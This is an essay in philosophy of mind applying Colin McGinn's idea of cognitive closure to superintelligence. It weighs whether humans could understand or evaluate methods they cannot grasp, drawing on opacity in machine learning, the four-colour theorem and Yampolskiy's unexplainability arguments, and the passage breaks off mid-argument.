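# Cognitive closure and superintelligence: whether people can assess actions they cannot understand

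## What McGinn meant by cognitive closure, and how it came to be applied to superintelligence

In the philosophy of mind, a kind of mind is cognitively closed to something when it cannot form the concepts it would need to grasp that thing, however long it tries and however much evidence it collects. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn used the term "cognitive closure" to explain why nobody has worked out how brains produce consciousness. Later writers applied the idea to artificial intelligence, suggesting that a machine far more intelligent than any person might think with concepts that no person could acquire. The idea can also suggest a stronger conclusion, that people could neither foresee nor judge what such a machine did.

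Such a machine is usually called a superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines this in his book *Superintelligence* as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted on the philosophy blog The Partially Examined Life, 2015). The definition concerns only performance, so it leaves open how the intellect thinks and whether people could learn its concepts.

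A person might also fail to understand any of three things: the action (what the machine does), the method (why doing it works) and the outcome (what results). In baking sourdough bread, for example, the action is mixing flour and water with a spoonful of old dough and leaving the bowl overnight. The method is fermentation, in which yeasts and bacteria in the old dough feed on sugars from the flour and give off gas, which the dough traps. The outcome is a risen loaf. Bakers made good leavened bread for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was, so they understood the action and the outcome without the method. A microbiologist who has never baked may fully understand the method but be unable to predict whether dough left in a cold kitchen will be ready by breakfast. Someone who buys the loaf may know only the outcome.

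### McGinn's definition

McGinn defines a type of mind as cognitively closed to a property or theory exactly when none of its ways of forming concepts could ever let it grasp that property or understand that theory. Because the definition applies to types of mind, a person who never studied physics is not closed to physics. Lacking data or time doesn't make a mind closed either, since it could still have every concept it needs.

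In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) summarise McGinn's idea with the stock example of a dog, which may learn that a lamp comes on when somebody presses a switch but can't be trained to grasp the concept of an electron. McGinn's own version uses a monkey. He offers a possible reason for this limit, drawn from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that every idea copies some sense impression. A mind that worked like that could never think about atoms, and so could never understand a theory that mentions them. McGinn thinks Hume was wrong about humans but perhaps right about dogs and monkeys.

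McGinn draws two consequences from closure. First, a mind's inability to grasp something is no evidence that the thing isn't real. Electrons exist whether or not monkeys can think about them, just as the invisible parts of the spectrum are as real as the visible parts. Second, a mind can notice a problem it cannot solve. Hume's sort of mind could observe that the pressure of a gas rises with its temperature and wonder whether this has to be so, but it could never find out, because the answer lies in molecular theory, which it cannot grasp.

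Closure is also relative in most cases. For example, armadillos cannot do elementary arithmetic, but people can. McGinn calls a problem *relatively* closed if some possible minds could solve it and others could not, and *absolutely* closed if no possible mind could solve it.

### Why he thought consciousness was closed to humans

McGinn developed the idea of cognitive closure to address the mind-body problem, the question of how conscious experience can depend on nerve tissue. He argues that some natural property of the brain accounts for consciousness, that humans are cognitively closed to this property, and that accepting this removes the philosophical mystery, leaving only a piece of science that humans cannot grasp.

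He calls the natural property P. He thinks P undeniably exists, for much the same reason that people believed life came from inorganic matter by some natural process before they could explain how. The alternatives are a miracle or a fact with no explanation, and he accepts neither. He spends most of the paper arguing that people cannot grasp P, and he considers two ways they might try.

One route is introspection, through which a person learns a good deal about what pain is like but nothing about how it depends on the brain. McGinn adds an argument about bats, starting from Thomas Nagel's point that humans cannot conceive of what echolocation is like for a bat. Someone who knew the property that links a bat's brain to its experiences would understand how the brain produces them, and it is hard to see how they could understand that without knowing what the experiences are like. Since no human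 can know what they are like, no human can have a theory of how the bat's brain produces them. The argument rules out only a general theory that covers bats (and Martians, McGinn says), not a theory of human consciousness alone.

The other route is to study the brain. Someone who looks at a living brain can see its shape, colour and texture, but not what its owner is experiencing. McGinn thinks this is because the senses present things as laid out in space. He cannot imagine any spatial property that would explain how a lump of tissue could be conscious, any more than he can for a rock.

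McGinn accepts that scientists routinely form ideas about things they cannot see, but he argues that they do it by extending what they observe. People get the concept of a molecule, for example, by picturing an ordinary object and then thinking of something much smaller of the same general kind. In his view, researchers will only ever need more physical properties to explain what they observe in the brain. They do not need consciousness to explain those observations, so they do not need whatever explains consciousness either.

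This last step is probably the weakest, because it assumes that the data are purely physical. People who study consciousness have both measurements of brains and reports of what the subjects felt, and they want to explain why the two go together. McGinn gives reasons why neither introspection alone nor perception alone would lead to P, but it is less clear that he has ruled out an inference from both. Vlerick and Boudry make a different objection, that his arguments show at most that people could not intuitively grasp the right theory (psychological closure) and leave open whether they could produce and state it (representational closure).

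Two further features of McGinn's view matter when applying it to machines. First, he suspects that the missing theory of consciousness is simpler than many that people already understand, because consciousness appeared early in evolution and is widespread among animals. He suspects people cannot grasp the theory because of the kind of concept it uses. Second, he concludes from this that more intelligence of the same sort would not help. Our descendants, however large their frontal lobes, will still be "stumped by the mind-body problem" as long as they form their concepts of the world from perception and introspection. A mind that could solve the problem would have to form concepts in a very different way, perhaps thinking about brains and experiences as people now think about numbers, and it might find the problem easy. McGinn leaves open whether such a mind is possible and says he would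 not be surprised if it were not.

McGinn's *Problems in Philosophy* (1993) extended the diagnosis to the self, meaning, free will and knowledge. In 1989 he had explicitly left out free will, which he then thought incoherent. He called the general position transcendental naturalism. It holds that the facts behind these puzzles are real and natural, but that humans cannot grasp them. He illustrated it with imaginary beings who cannot help thinking of matter as continuous. They can picture gaps between objects but never inside one. They therefore find it deeply baffling that an object can be compressed or cut in half, which elementary science explains to us.

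In the book, McGinn also offers a conjecture about why human thought has the limits it does, which he calls CALM, for "Combinatorial Atomism with Lawlike Mappings". As Vlerick and Boudry summarise it, people understand a thing by treating it as a set of basic elements that combine under laws, the way atoms make up molecules. McGinn says conscious states are not such products of brain components, so human thought cannot grasp how the brain gives rise to them. He would like a full theory of the limits of human reason, comparable to the grammars linguists use to describe the limits of the human language faculty, and CALM is a conjecture about what that theory might be. He asks readers only to take transcendental naturalism seriously as something that may be true, and says it's their own business if they end up believing it.

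### Chomsky, Fodor and Nagel

McGinn credits earlier philosophers and scientists who had reached similar views. In the 1970s, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *problems*, which human minds are in principle equipped to solve, from *mysteries*, which are beyond them. McGinn adopted both terms and stressed that the line between them differs from species to species, so children of one species might solve what is a mystery to another. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of psychology, wrote of "epistemic boundedness", which Vlerick and Boudry treat as another name for cognitive closure.

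Nagel contributed the realism, arguing in 1986 that reality may have properties that humans can never grasp. But he was more hopeful than McGinn about consciousness, and speculated that people might one day devise an "objective phenomenology", a way to describe experiences that doesn't depend on having had them. McGinn doubts that the notion is coherent. Vlerick and Boudry class all four men as pessimists who infer from the evolution of the human brain that there are limits on what it can know. McGinn and others with similar views are also called "new mysterians".

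### From philosophical problems to machines

McGinn came close to the subject of superintelligence in 1993, when he remarked that a being who found our philosophical questions easy might answer them by methods we could not conceive of even in rough outline. He was not talking about methods of getting things done in the world.

Several of the writers who took the idea further were also thinking about philosophy, and they were enthusiastic about surpassing human limits. In *Prolegomena to Any Future Philosophy* (2002), the philosopher Mark Walker proposed that if human philosophers are not up to the ambitions of their subject, people should create better ones, as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. His candidates included a future supercomputer and a genetically engineered primate with a brain of 2,200 cubic centimetres, compared with about 1,300 for a human and about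 400 for a great ape of human body size. He hypothesised that such a primate could think about aspects of the universe that humans cannot, and that its ability would exceed human ability by as much as human ability exceeds a chimpanzee's.

Walker admits that brain size may turn out to be neither necessary nor sufficient. A worse problem, if McGinn is right, is that the big-brained primate would presumably still learn about the world through perception and about itself through introspection, and so could understand consciousness no better than we can.

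Verdoux (2010), in *Risk Mysterianism and Cognitive Boosters*, brought the mysterians' label into futures studies and applied it to risk. Shanahan (2012) asked how much more inscrutable to us an "AI+" would be, meaning a successor engineered by, or grown out of, a human-level AI. He stipulated that making a human-level AI faster, larger or more numerous would not be enough to produce an AI+. His question is therefore closer to McGinn's, because it concerns a different kind of mind rather than more of the same kind.

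Torres (2014), in *Transhumanism and Philosophy*, gives the clearest statement of how cognitive closure applies to superintelligence. The boundary between problems and mysteries depends on the type of mind. A superintelligence would be another type of mind, so it could have access to a much larger set of concepts, many of them permanently unavailable to people. Torres also distinguishes two kinds of closure. People can ask how consciousness arises but cannot answer, whereas a dog cannot even ask what a palindrome is and doesn't know that it is missing anything.

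Torres hopes that such a machine would finally make progress on the old questions of philosophy, but does not say whether people could foresee or judge the effects of what it did. Philosophy Now's *The Future of Philosophy is CYBORG* expresses much the same hope and quotes Walker's slogan that philosophy ought to abandon us.

### The argument in steps

The worry about superintelligence needs more than Torres's conclusion. Written out, it goes something like this:

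1. There are effective methods that are cognitively closed to humans. They work, and no human could form the concepts needed to grasp why.
2. A superintelligence would find such methods and use them.
3. So humans could not understand what it does.
4. So humans could not anticipate or evaluate the effects.

McGinn's thesis lends some support to the thought behind premise 1, since it gives a reason to believe that some truths are closed to humans. But premise 1 still needs its own defence, because McGinn's examples are answers to philosophical questions. A being that knew how brains produce consciousness could perhaps do remarkable things with that knowledge, but McGinn's 1989 paper contains no argument that it could. Ordinary practical problems, such as how to build a better battery, also don't produce the peculiar bafflement that first made him suspect closure. That doesn't prove they are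 open to us, because closure of the dog-and-palindrome sort would produce no bafflement.

Premise 2 does not follow from the definition of superintelligence. A system could far outperform people in nearly every domain while using only concepts that people could learn. Torres allows for this with a "weak" superintelligence, which would know everything humanity has worked out so far and connect it at great speed, but would have no new kinds of thought. For McGinn, too, a closed subject becomes accessible through a different way of forming concepts, and greater ability doesn't guarantee one.

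The phrase "what it does" in step 3 could mean the action or the method. People by definition cannot understand a method that is closed to them, but they may still be able to describe the action completely: the machine ordered these chemicals, mixed them in this order and heated the result to 80 degrees.

Step 4 moves from the method to the outcome, and McGinn's own examples count against making that move automatically. His Humean mind cannot know why a gas behaves as it does, but it has observed that pressure rises with temperature, and it could use that fact. Humans are in a similar position with consciousness, since McGinn says that changes in the brain correlate with changes in experience. Anaesthetists rely on this correlation to predict that a patient will lose consciousness and later regain it. They can also tell whether it went well, even though, if McGinn is right, no human will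 ever understand why a change in the brain should make experience stop. But anaesthetists can draw on a vast number of earlier operations. There would be no such record for an action that nobody has tried before, so the example does not show that people could judge a superintelligence's actions.

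## Telling cognitive closure apart from other failures to understand

Someone who claims that humans could not understand a machine's method may mean that no human mind could ever form the concepts it depends on, or only that the method is secret, very long, or not yet studied. Secrecy, length and lack of study have remedies, such as disclosure or teaching, but these would not help a mind that was cognitively closed to the method.

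### Three conditions for closure

Vlerick and Boudry find three conditions in McGinn's work, and a failure to understand must meet all three to count as cognitive closure.

A failure to understand is cognitive closure only if the obstacle lies in the mind that is trying to understand. If a much more capable mind would do no better with the same evidence, the failure isn't closure. For example, we can't observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe because of where and when we live, and an alien with a far better brain living here and now couldn't either. Similarly, if a natural process is truly indeterministic, even a godlike mind could not predict its outcome with certainty.

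Cognitive closure also requires that people could not find the answer even in principle. A question that stays unanswered forever because nobody will pay for the research doesn't qualify. In *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, Vlerick (2014) describes this as a physical impossibility, meaning that brains wired like ours could not find the answer. Closure is very hard to establish because the claim covers all possible future science as well as today's. Fodor and Chomsky argue that some truths must be beyond us but don't say which, and Vlerick doubts that anyone could show this of a particular truth. A diagnosis of closure therefore rests on the failure of other explanations, and a later discovery could overturn it.

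Finally, cognitive closure requires a complete inability to understand. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science*, contrast running into a wall, which is what closure would be, with getting bogged down in a swamp, where each step takes more effort than the last but progress never becomes impossible. Someone who reports that a field keeps getting harder is describing the swamp.

McGinn's definition of cognitive closure covers both properties and theories, but Vlerick argues that people can be closed to a theory without being closed to the properties it describes. Alien scientists might describe the world in ways that no human could follow, but humans might still be able to describe the same things in another way. Most physicists, for example, represent the state of a quantum system as a vector, but they can use a quite different mathematical device, the Wigner function, and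 get the same predictions. So if nobody could understand a superintelligence's own account of its method, people might still understand a different account.

### Stating a theory without grasping it

Vlerick and Boudry distinguish representational closure, the inability to produce the true theory, from psychological closure, the inability to grasp it. Someone with only psychological closure could write down a true theory and calculate with it but have no intuitive feel for it. In a 2020 paper with Edis, they rename psychological closure "imaginative closure" and illustrate the difference with the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Mathematicians can work out how many faces, edges and corners a tesseract has, but it is doubtful that any can picture one the way they picture a cube.

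Vlerick and Boudry get four combinations out of this:

1. People can state the true theory and also grasp it. Most educated people are in this position with the theory that germs cause disease.
2. People can neither produce the true theory nor grasp it, and it would still make no sense if someone magically handed it to them. McGinn thinks humans are in this position with consciousness, as dogs are with electrons.
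3. People cannot reach the true theory but do grasp a false one. If McGinn is right, a philosopher who believes that an immaterial soul moves the body is in this position.
4. People can state and use the true theory but cannot grasp it. Vlerick and Boudry's candidate is quantum mechanics.

In quantum mechanics a particle can be in a superposition, which Vlerick and Boudry describe as being at two locations at the same time. Physicists give each possibility a number called an amplitude (generally a complex number) and square its size to get a probability. Suppose a particle can reach a point on a screen by two routes, with an amplitude of 0.5 for one and −0.5 for the other. If only one route is open, the probability of reaching that point is 0.25. If both are open, physicists add the amplitudes before squaring and get zero, so the particle never lands there. The arithmetic is easy to follow,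 but it is much harder to imagine what the particle is doing. Richard Feynman, who won a Nobel prize for his work on the subject, said that nobody understands quantum mechanics.

Even this may not be a clean case of psychological closure, because understanding seems to get gradually harder rather than stop at a fixed limit. Boudry and colleagues report that beginners have to trust the mathematics, while experts often know what sort of result to expect before they do the detailed calculation, and can sense that a conclusion is wrong without being able to say why.

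The distinction matters for superintelligence because a machine could supply a theory that no human would have found. If people could then state the theory and use it, their position would be roughly that of physicists with quantum mechanics, who are baffled by it in some ways but can use it to make very accurate predictions.

### Did McGinn confuse the two?

Vlerick and Boudry accuse McGinn of equivocating on the word "understanding". In one sense, a person understands something by having accurate and connected ideas about it, so someone who thinks the sun circles the earth doesn't understand sunrise. In the other sense, a person understands a theory by grasping it, whether or not it is true, so a historian can understand Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy even though it is false. McGinn concludes that the true theory of consciousness is out of reach, but much of the evidence he gave in 1993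 is that the subject is "numbingly difficult to make sense of" and makes the head spin, which concerns only whether people can grasp it.

Boudry and colleagues ask whether McGinn would call humans closed to quantum mechanics. If so, closure is compatible with extremely accurate science. If not, bafflement is only weak evidence of closure, since quantum mechanics is baffling too. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, accepts the charge of equivocation and adds that scientists working together can build theories well beyond what any one of them can grasp.

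Arıkan Sandıkçıoğlu (2020) defends McGinn in *McGinn'in Bilişsel Kapalılık Tezinin Bir Değerlendirmesi*. A seven-year-old who has just learned to read could pick up a coherent set of true statements from a book of Newtonian physics, but it would be odd to say that the child understood Newton. Understanding also requires seeing how the statements explain and imply one another. On this reading, McGinn's idea of closure always included the failure to grasp these connections, so arguments about grasping support it directly.

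The child does show that reciting a theory isn't enough. But physicists do far more than recite quantum mechanics. They calculate results that nobody has measured yet and catch mistakes in one another's work. The defence also makes closure much less alarming, because if failing to grasp a theory is enough to make people closed to it, they can be closed to a theory and still use it to make predictions.

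Arıkan Sandıkçıoğlu makes a better objection to the third combination. Vlerick and Boudry give Aristotle's physics and Ptolemy's astronomy as further examples of it, but these don't fit their own definition, which requires a limit in principle. People were never cognitively closed to the motions of the planets, since they eventually got them right.

The charge of equivocation also does not address part of McGinn's case. In 1989 he argued that people could not form the concept of the property that links brain and experience, and nobody can state a theory without its concepts. If that argument worked, it would establish representational closure as well. Arias Domínguez objects that Einstein built his concept of spacetime from Riemann's geometry rather than by extrapolating from perception, and that McGinn never explains why researchers on consciousness couldn't find their concepts in a similar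 way.

### Questions that nobody can ask

Torres describes two versions of closure, being unable to answer a question and being unable even to ask it. If people have asked a question for centuries and made no progress, they have some reason to suspect the first. But what Torres calls "unknowable unknowns" cause no puzzlement, just as palindromes don't puzzle a dog, so a lack of puzzlement is no evidence that people understand.

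A superintelligence's results could prompt questions that people would not otherwise have asked. If it made a wire that carried current without loss on a hot day, engineers would want to know how, even if the idea behind it would never have occurred to them. But people have to notice that something needs explaining. A dog whose owner goes out to work sees the owner leave each morning and return each evening, and presumably finds nothing strange in it, though it has no concept of a salary. People watching a superintelligence might similarly settle on a familiar but wrong explanation of what it was doing. A claim to understand its actions therefore needs checking as much as a claim that nobody could understand them, and one way to check is to see whether the explanation correctly predicts anything new.

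### Five lesser conditions

Most failures to understand have more ordinary causes. The table lists five of them, starting with those that are usually the easiest to check.

| Why people don't understand | The sign | The cure |
|---|---|---|
| They lack background facts | People with the right training do understand | Teaching |
| Someone is withholding information | Somebody knows the answer, or holds the records that contain it, and won't share | Disclosure |
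| The argument is too long for one person | A trained person can check whichever step you pick, but nobody can get through them all | Dividing the work, having a computer check it, or finding a shorter argument |
| The system is opaque | People can see its parts, but cannot say how they produced the output | Better tools for reading the system, or a simpler system |
| Nobody knows yet | No expert has the answer, but work on the question is making progress | More research |

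Several of these failures can occur at once. A patient who wants to know why a hospital's software flagged her scan may lack the mathematics, and the manufacturer may refuse to show her the code. Even if she learned the mathematics and saw the code, she might find that the developers couldn't explain the result either.

These signs can also be wrong. A medieval observer shown an air conditioner would find nobody who could explain it to him, even though he was capable of learning the physics.

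Length is a weaker obstacle than it looks, because people can share the work. Boudry and colleagues think that probably no single scientist understands every detail of how physicists discovered the Higgs boson, but that the scientific community as a whole does. Sometimes a single reader just needs patience. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) gives the example of a judge's 200-page opinion, which is hard to follow but which any sufficiently diligent reader can understand.

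Opacity is easier to mistake for closure, partly because writers use the word broadly. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) cites Jenna Burrell, who counts "technical illiteracy" as a form of opacity, though training would fix it. The paper also describes virtually all machine-learning systems trained on large datasets as opaque in principle as well as in practice. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) explains that for Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, opacity is relative to a particular agent, and is "essential" when that agent could not possibly know all the elements that matter.

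This need not be closure. A person may have all the concepts needed to understand any one element of a system but be unable to know every element because there are too many. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* makes a more useful distinction. It calls an agent's reasoning opaque when people lack the tools to read it. Only what it calls incomprehensible reasoning, which human minds could not follow even with full access, resembles closure.

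Ignorance that everybody shares is the hardest of the five to tell from closure. Vlerick's example is heredity, which before the discovery of DNA was an unsolved problem and not a mystery in Chomsky's sense. That is easier to see in hindsight. Arias Domínguez recalls that Lord Kelvin, one of the leading physicists of the nineteenth century, could not imagine any source for the energy of the stars except gravity, and mocked the idea of another. In 1920, after a generation of work on radioactivity and the atom, Arthur Eddington suggested nuclear fusion. So being unable to imagine an answer, even for decades, doesn't show that people are closed to it. When a question has stalled completely, continuing to work on it may be the only way to tell whether people are closed to the answer or just haven't found it yet.

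### Metformin, the four-colour theorem and a network's weights

*The Legibility Problem* (Carter, 2026) mentions the diabetes drug metformin, which millions of people have taken over some 70 years although researchers still don't fully understand how it works. Teaching and disclosure wouldn't help, because no expert has the full answer and nobody is hiding it. Nor is there a finished explanation that is too long to read. The remaining possibilities are shared ignorance and closure, and shared ignorance fits much better. Researchers have part of the answer, and the explanations they are testing use ordinary biochemical concepts, such as the drug's effects on how liver cells produce energy. Closure would become a serious possibility if biochemists had traced every reaction the drug takes part in and still couldn't see why blood sugar fell. Doctors can still predict what metformin will do for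 their patients from the results of animal studies and clinical trials.

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions that share a border have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of them. They showed that this map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. They also showed that if a map contains any of these arrangements, a four-colouring of some smaller map can be used to construct a four-colouring of the original. Four colours are enough for every map smaller than the smallest exception, so they must be enough for that map too. This contradiction shows that no map needs five colours.

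A good student could learn these ideas and check any one of the colourings by hand. Appel and Haken used a computer because there were far too many colourings to check by hand, so the obstacle is the proof's length. Efforts to overcome it have worked fairly well. In the 1990s other mathematicians cut the list to 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier announced a version in which a proof-checking program had verified every step. Still, no person has gone through the whole proof unaided.

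Some mathematicians also complain that the proof doesn't show why four colours are enough. There may be a short, illuminating proof that nobody has found, in which case this is shared ignorance. If there is no such proof, a superintelligence couldn't find one either, so the obstacle would not lie in human minds.

A neural network's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. If a company keeps them private, outsiders lack information, but publishing them would not be enough to make the network understandable. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that even designers with full access to the learning process may not understand how a network learns. Designers don't lack background either, since *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) notes that even students in a first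 course on machine learning often write the training procedure themselves. The program measures the error in the network's output, works out how much each weight contributed to it, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. A person can understand these steps and still have difficulty understanding the network they produce.

Part of this difficulty is the length of the computation. Each operation in the trained network is simple arithmetic, and *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) calls such networks "fully transparent" in a mathematical sense. But people cannot follow all the computations "within reasonable time", in the words of Beisbart and Räz, quoted in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026). The rest of the difficulty is opacity, which arises because nobody designed the algorithm that a trained network carries out. Even a person who somehow followed every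 multiplication might not know what the network was doing, whereas Appel and Haken knew what each part of their proof was for because they had designed it.

People's failure to understand machine learning systems could also be a case of cognitive closure. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) quotes Alvarado and Humphreys, who observe that some of the representations inside these systems match no familiar concept in language and ask whether some might be "permanently unknowable". But people may still be able to form an unfamiliar concept, as they did with the concepts of the electron and the gene. Stronger evidence of closure would be a feature of a network that researchers had isolated and could turn up or down with predictable effects, but that still made no sense to anyone after years of study. Even then, people could describe the feature and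 use it, so they might only be in the position that physicists are in with quantum mechanics.

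## Weighing the case that a superintelligence's methods would be closed to us

Nobody has yet identified a working method that no human could ever understand, and it is hard to see how anyone could prove that a particular method was beyond all human understanding. Writers who expect a superintelligence to have such methods argue instead from general facts, such as the limits of other animals or theorems about computation.

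### The analogy with animals

The most popular argument compares people with dogs. Boudry (2017), in *Are there “mysteries” that will forever baffle us?*, gives the version that McGinn's allies use: a dog will never understand prime numbers or polyphonic music, so there are bound to be mysteries for humans too. Written out, it goes:

1. Dogs are cognitively closed to some things, such as prime numbers.
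2. Human minds are products of evolution, as dogs' minds are.
3. So humans are cognitively closed to some things too.

Both premises are true, but they support the conclusion only if a shared evolutionary origin is a relevant similarity. Demircioglu (2016), in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, gives an example of an irrelevant similarity. Two books may have covers of the same colour, but that is no reason to think that if one is worth reading, the other is too.

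The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Uriah Kriegel think that language spoils the comparison. A dog can't understand even a question about prime numbers, whereas people can ask how the brain produces consciousness. Dennett argues that if people can in principle understand every sentence, they should also be able to understand the series of sentences that best states the answer. He pictures the Library of Babel, an imaginary library containing every possible book. One of those books must be the best account of consciousness in under 500 pages of short English sentences, and a person could read it. (The physicist David Deutsch goes further and argues that people can understand anything that can be explained.)

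In Kriegel's version, nobody fully understands a problem without being able to conceive of what would solve it. Bevandić (2017), in *Objections to McGinn's Cognitive Closure Argument*, illustrates this with the question of what John weighs. Someone who understands the question may not know the answer, but does know that "150 pounds" would be an answer and "yes" would not. Rats don't grasp trigonometry, and trigonometric problems don't trouble them. Consciousness does trouble people, so on Kriegel's view they must be able to understand possible solutions.

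Even if Kriegel is right about questions, this doesn't follow. People might be able to understand the solution, or they might not fully understand the problem. Demircioglu also points out that it takes little to understand a question in the ordinary sense. Someone who asks what physicists mean by "space-time" has asked about space-time, even with no idea what sort of answer to expect. People could always ask why a superintelligence's plan worked, but being able to ask wouldn't indicate whether they could follow the answer.

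Dennett's library argument has a similar weakness. The best account of consciousness in short English sentences might still be a poor one, just as the best ten-word description of a symphony is still inadequate. A reader might also understand every sentence without seeing how they fit together.

Demircioglu's main reply distinguishes linguistic from non-linguistic closure. A creature's closure to a property is linguistic if grasping the property would require understanding questions about it, and non-linguistic if it would not. Dennett himself accepted that a chimpanzee may readily grasp something that a dog cannot. Neither animal has a human language, so the difference between them presumably has some other cause. If animals can be closed to things for reasons unrelated to language, having a language doesn't show that humans are free of such limits.

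This reply successfully defends the analogy, but the analogy supports only a modest conclusion. Demircioglu compares it with an argument by the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who suggested that other planets might have life because they resemble the earth in having moons and receiving sunlight. Reid's argument made life elsewhere a hypothesis worth taking seriously, and McGinn's does the same for human closure. That is much weaker than showing that humans are in fact closed to something. Kriegel doesn't deny the possibility either, and accepts that nobody can presume an evolved mind to be immune to every kind of ignorance in principle.

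The claim that a superintelligence's methods would be closed to us requires considerably more than the claim that some things are closed to humans. Some of those things would have to be useful methods, and they would have to work so much better than the methods people can grasp that a superintelligence would use them instead. The comparison with dogs gives this some support. A rabies vaccine is far more useful to a dog than anything a dog could think of, and the dog can never understand why it works. If people stood to a superintelligence as dogs stand to vets, the methods they couldn't grasp might be the most useful ones.

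But the question is whether a superintelligence's methods would be closed to people as medicine is closed to dogs. Dogs have no medicine, while human medicine keeps improving, and nobody knows whether its remaining problems require a new kind of concept or more work with the present kind. The gap between dogs and people shows that such a gap can exist, but not that there is another one above us.

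A dog being vaccinated also differs from people facing a superintelligence in what it can find out without the missing concept. McGinn (2021), in *Cognitive Closure De Dicto and De Re*, says that apes lack both the concept of dark matter and any acquaintance with it. He calls the conceptual limit closure *de dicto* and the limit on what a creature can think about at all closure *de re*, and notes that a creature can have one without the other. A dog has no concept of a vaccine. It can see and smell the syringe, but it can't connect the injection with a disease it never catches. People who lacked the concepts behind a superintelligence's treatment could still give it to half a group of patients and count how many in each half fell ill.

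### The argument from evolution

A second argument starts from the structure of the human mind and doesn't need the comparison with dogs. Vlerick sets out Fodor's version roughly as follows:

1. Human minds have a built-in structure.
2. A mind with a built-in structure can form only some of the possible beliefs about the world.
3. A mind with such a limit cannot reach some important truths.
4. So some important truths are closed to humans.

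Fodor observes that something with no structure, such as a brick, has no beliefs and learns nothing. Any structure that enables a mind to think some thoughts will presumably prevent it from thinking others. Chomsky makes a similar case about science. He suggests that an inborn "science forming faculty" gives people access to only some possible theories, just as an inborn language faculty enables children to learn only some possible grammars.

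Evolution gives a further reason for pessimism, because natural selection shaped the brain to help our ancestors survive and reproduce, and they had no use for theories of consciousness. The psychologist Steven Pinker, much like McGinn in his CALM conjecture, suspects that our minds, which work by combining parts, are poorly suited to problems that don't seem to break into parts, such as consciousness and free will.

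Vlerick accepts that human minds have limits but denies that this implies some truths are beyond our reach. One of his reasons is the point about alien scientists, that people might be able to describe in their own terms what another mind describes in terms they can't follow. For example, one creature might locate points in space by numerical coordinates and another by frames within frames, with equal precision. To establish closure, Fodor would have to show that some truth can't be expressed in any form humans can understand.

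Vlerick's other reason is that Fodor, Chomsky and McGinn consider the mind without its tools. McGinn compared the hardest philosophical problems to flying, which he said people shouldn't attempt. Vlerick replies that people fly in aeroplanes. In the same way, they think with the help of mathematics, writing, instruments and one another's work.

McGinn could object that more thinking power of the same kind won't produce a new kind of concept. But Vlerick argues that tools change how people reason as well as how much they can do. Kant held that people could conceive of space and time only as independent and absolute, but Einstein used mathematics to replace that conception with another. Someone assessing the limits of the human mind in Kant's day might have concluded that people could never conceive of relativity.

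To prove closure, then, someone would have to show that no possible tool could help, and nobody can list all the tools of the future. That is a fair objection to Fodor, but for the same reason, nobody can show that a suitable tool will always turn up. Vlerick claims only that closure does not follow from the brain's limits, and he accepts that some aspects of the world may be beyond us.

Some of his examples also involve less than understanding. One comes from Fodor's critic Rellihan, who argues that people can acquire a concept by deferring to experts or scientific instruments. A colour-blind man identifies red objects by asking his wife which ones are red. He can sort objects correctly without knowing what red looks like, but he has to trust her. If only a superintelligence could detect some property, people could work with that property too, but they would have to trust the machine.

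Fodor's argument has a further problem when applied to superintelligence, because a superintelligence would also have a built-in structure. If the argument is sound, some truths are closed to the machine too, and the argument doesn't imply that the machine could reach the truths that people can't.

### Yampolskiy's impossibility claims

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues about AI directly. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, makes two claims about advanced systems, which he keeps separate from his claim that people could not predict them. *Unexplainability* means that for some decisions no explanation is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. *Incomprehensibility* means that for some decisions no human could completely understand any 100% accurate explanation. His case for both goes roughly like this:

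1. An advanced system's decision depends on a huge number of factors.
2. An explanation that includes them all is too complex for people to understand.
3. An explanation that leaves some out is not accurate.
4. So no explanation of such a decision is both accurate and comprehensible.

He gives the example of a network that approves or refuses mortgages based on 100 facts about each applicant. A list of all 100 with their weights would be little use to the applicant. The bank could instead mention only the two most important, but the other 98 also contributed, and without them the decision might have been different.

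The conclusion depends heavily on the figure of 100%. A loan applicant who learns that she would have succeeded with half as much debt has learned something true and useful, though the explanation is incomplete. Yampolskiy applies his standard to people too, and they fail it because they can't explain how they recognise faces and often make up reasons for what they have done. By that standard, people can't explain many of their own decisions, yet others manage to judge those decisions.

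Yampolskiy also says that no non-trivial explanation can be both accurate and understandable, which is too strong. In his example, a chess program explains why it gave up its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. If the mate took two moves, a beginner could follow a complete explanation.

He supports the trade-off with a theorem about compression. There are eight strings of three bits, but only seven shorter strings (four of two bits, two of one bit, and the empty string). In general, there are 2^N strings of N bits and 2^N − 1 shorter ones, so no method can give every string its own shorter description. Yampolskiy goes beyond this proven result when he treats an explanation as a compressed version of the system and its data, and infers that some decisions have no short explanation.

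He doesn't prove that the decisions of real systems are among the incompressible cases. A system that predicts well has presumably learned regularities, and regularities make compression possible. Incompressible things can also be easy to understand. The record of a thousand coin tosses usually can't be shortened much, but a child could understand everything in it.

Yampolskiy objects that a system limited to decisions it can explain would sometimes have to pass over the best one. This objection matters more than the theorem, because it bears on whether incomprehensible methods would be worth using. But he does not estimate how much worse the explainable decisions would be. If the difference were small, people could insist on explainable decisions and lose little.

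His other mathematical arguments have the same pattern of a proved result followed by an unproved application:

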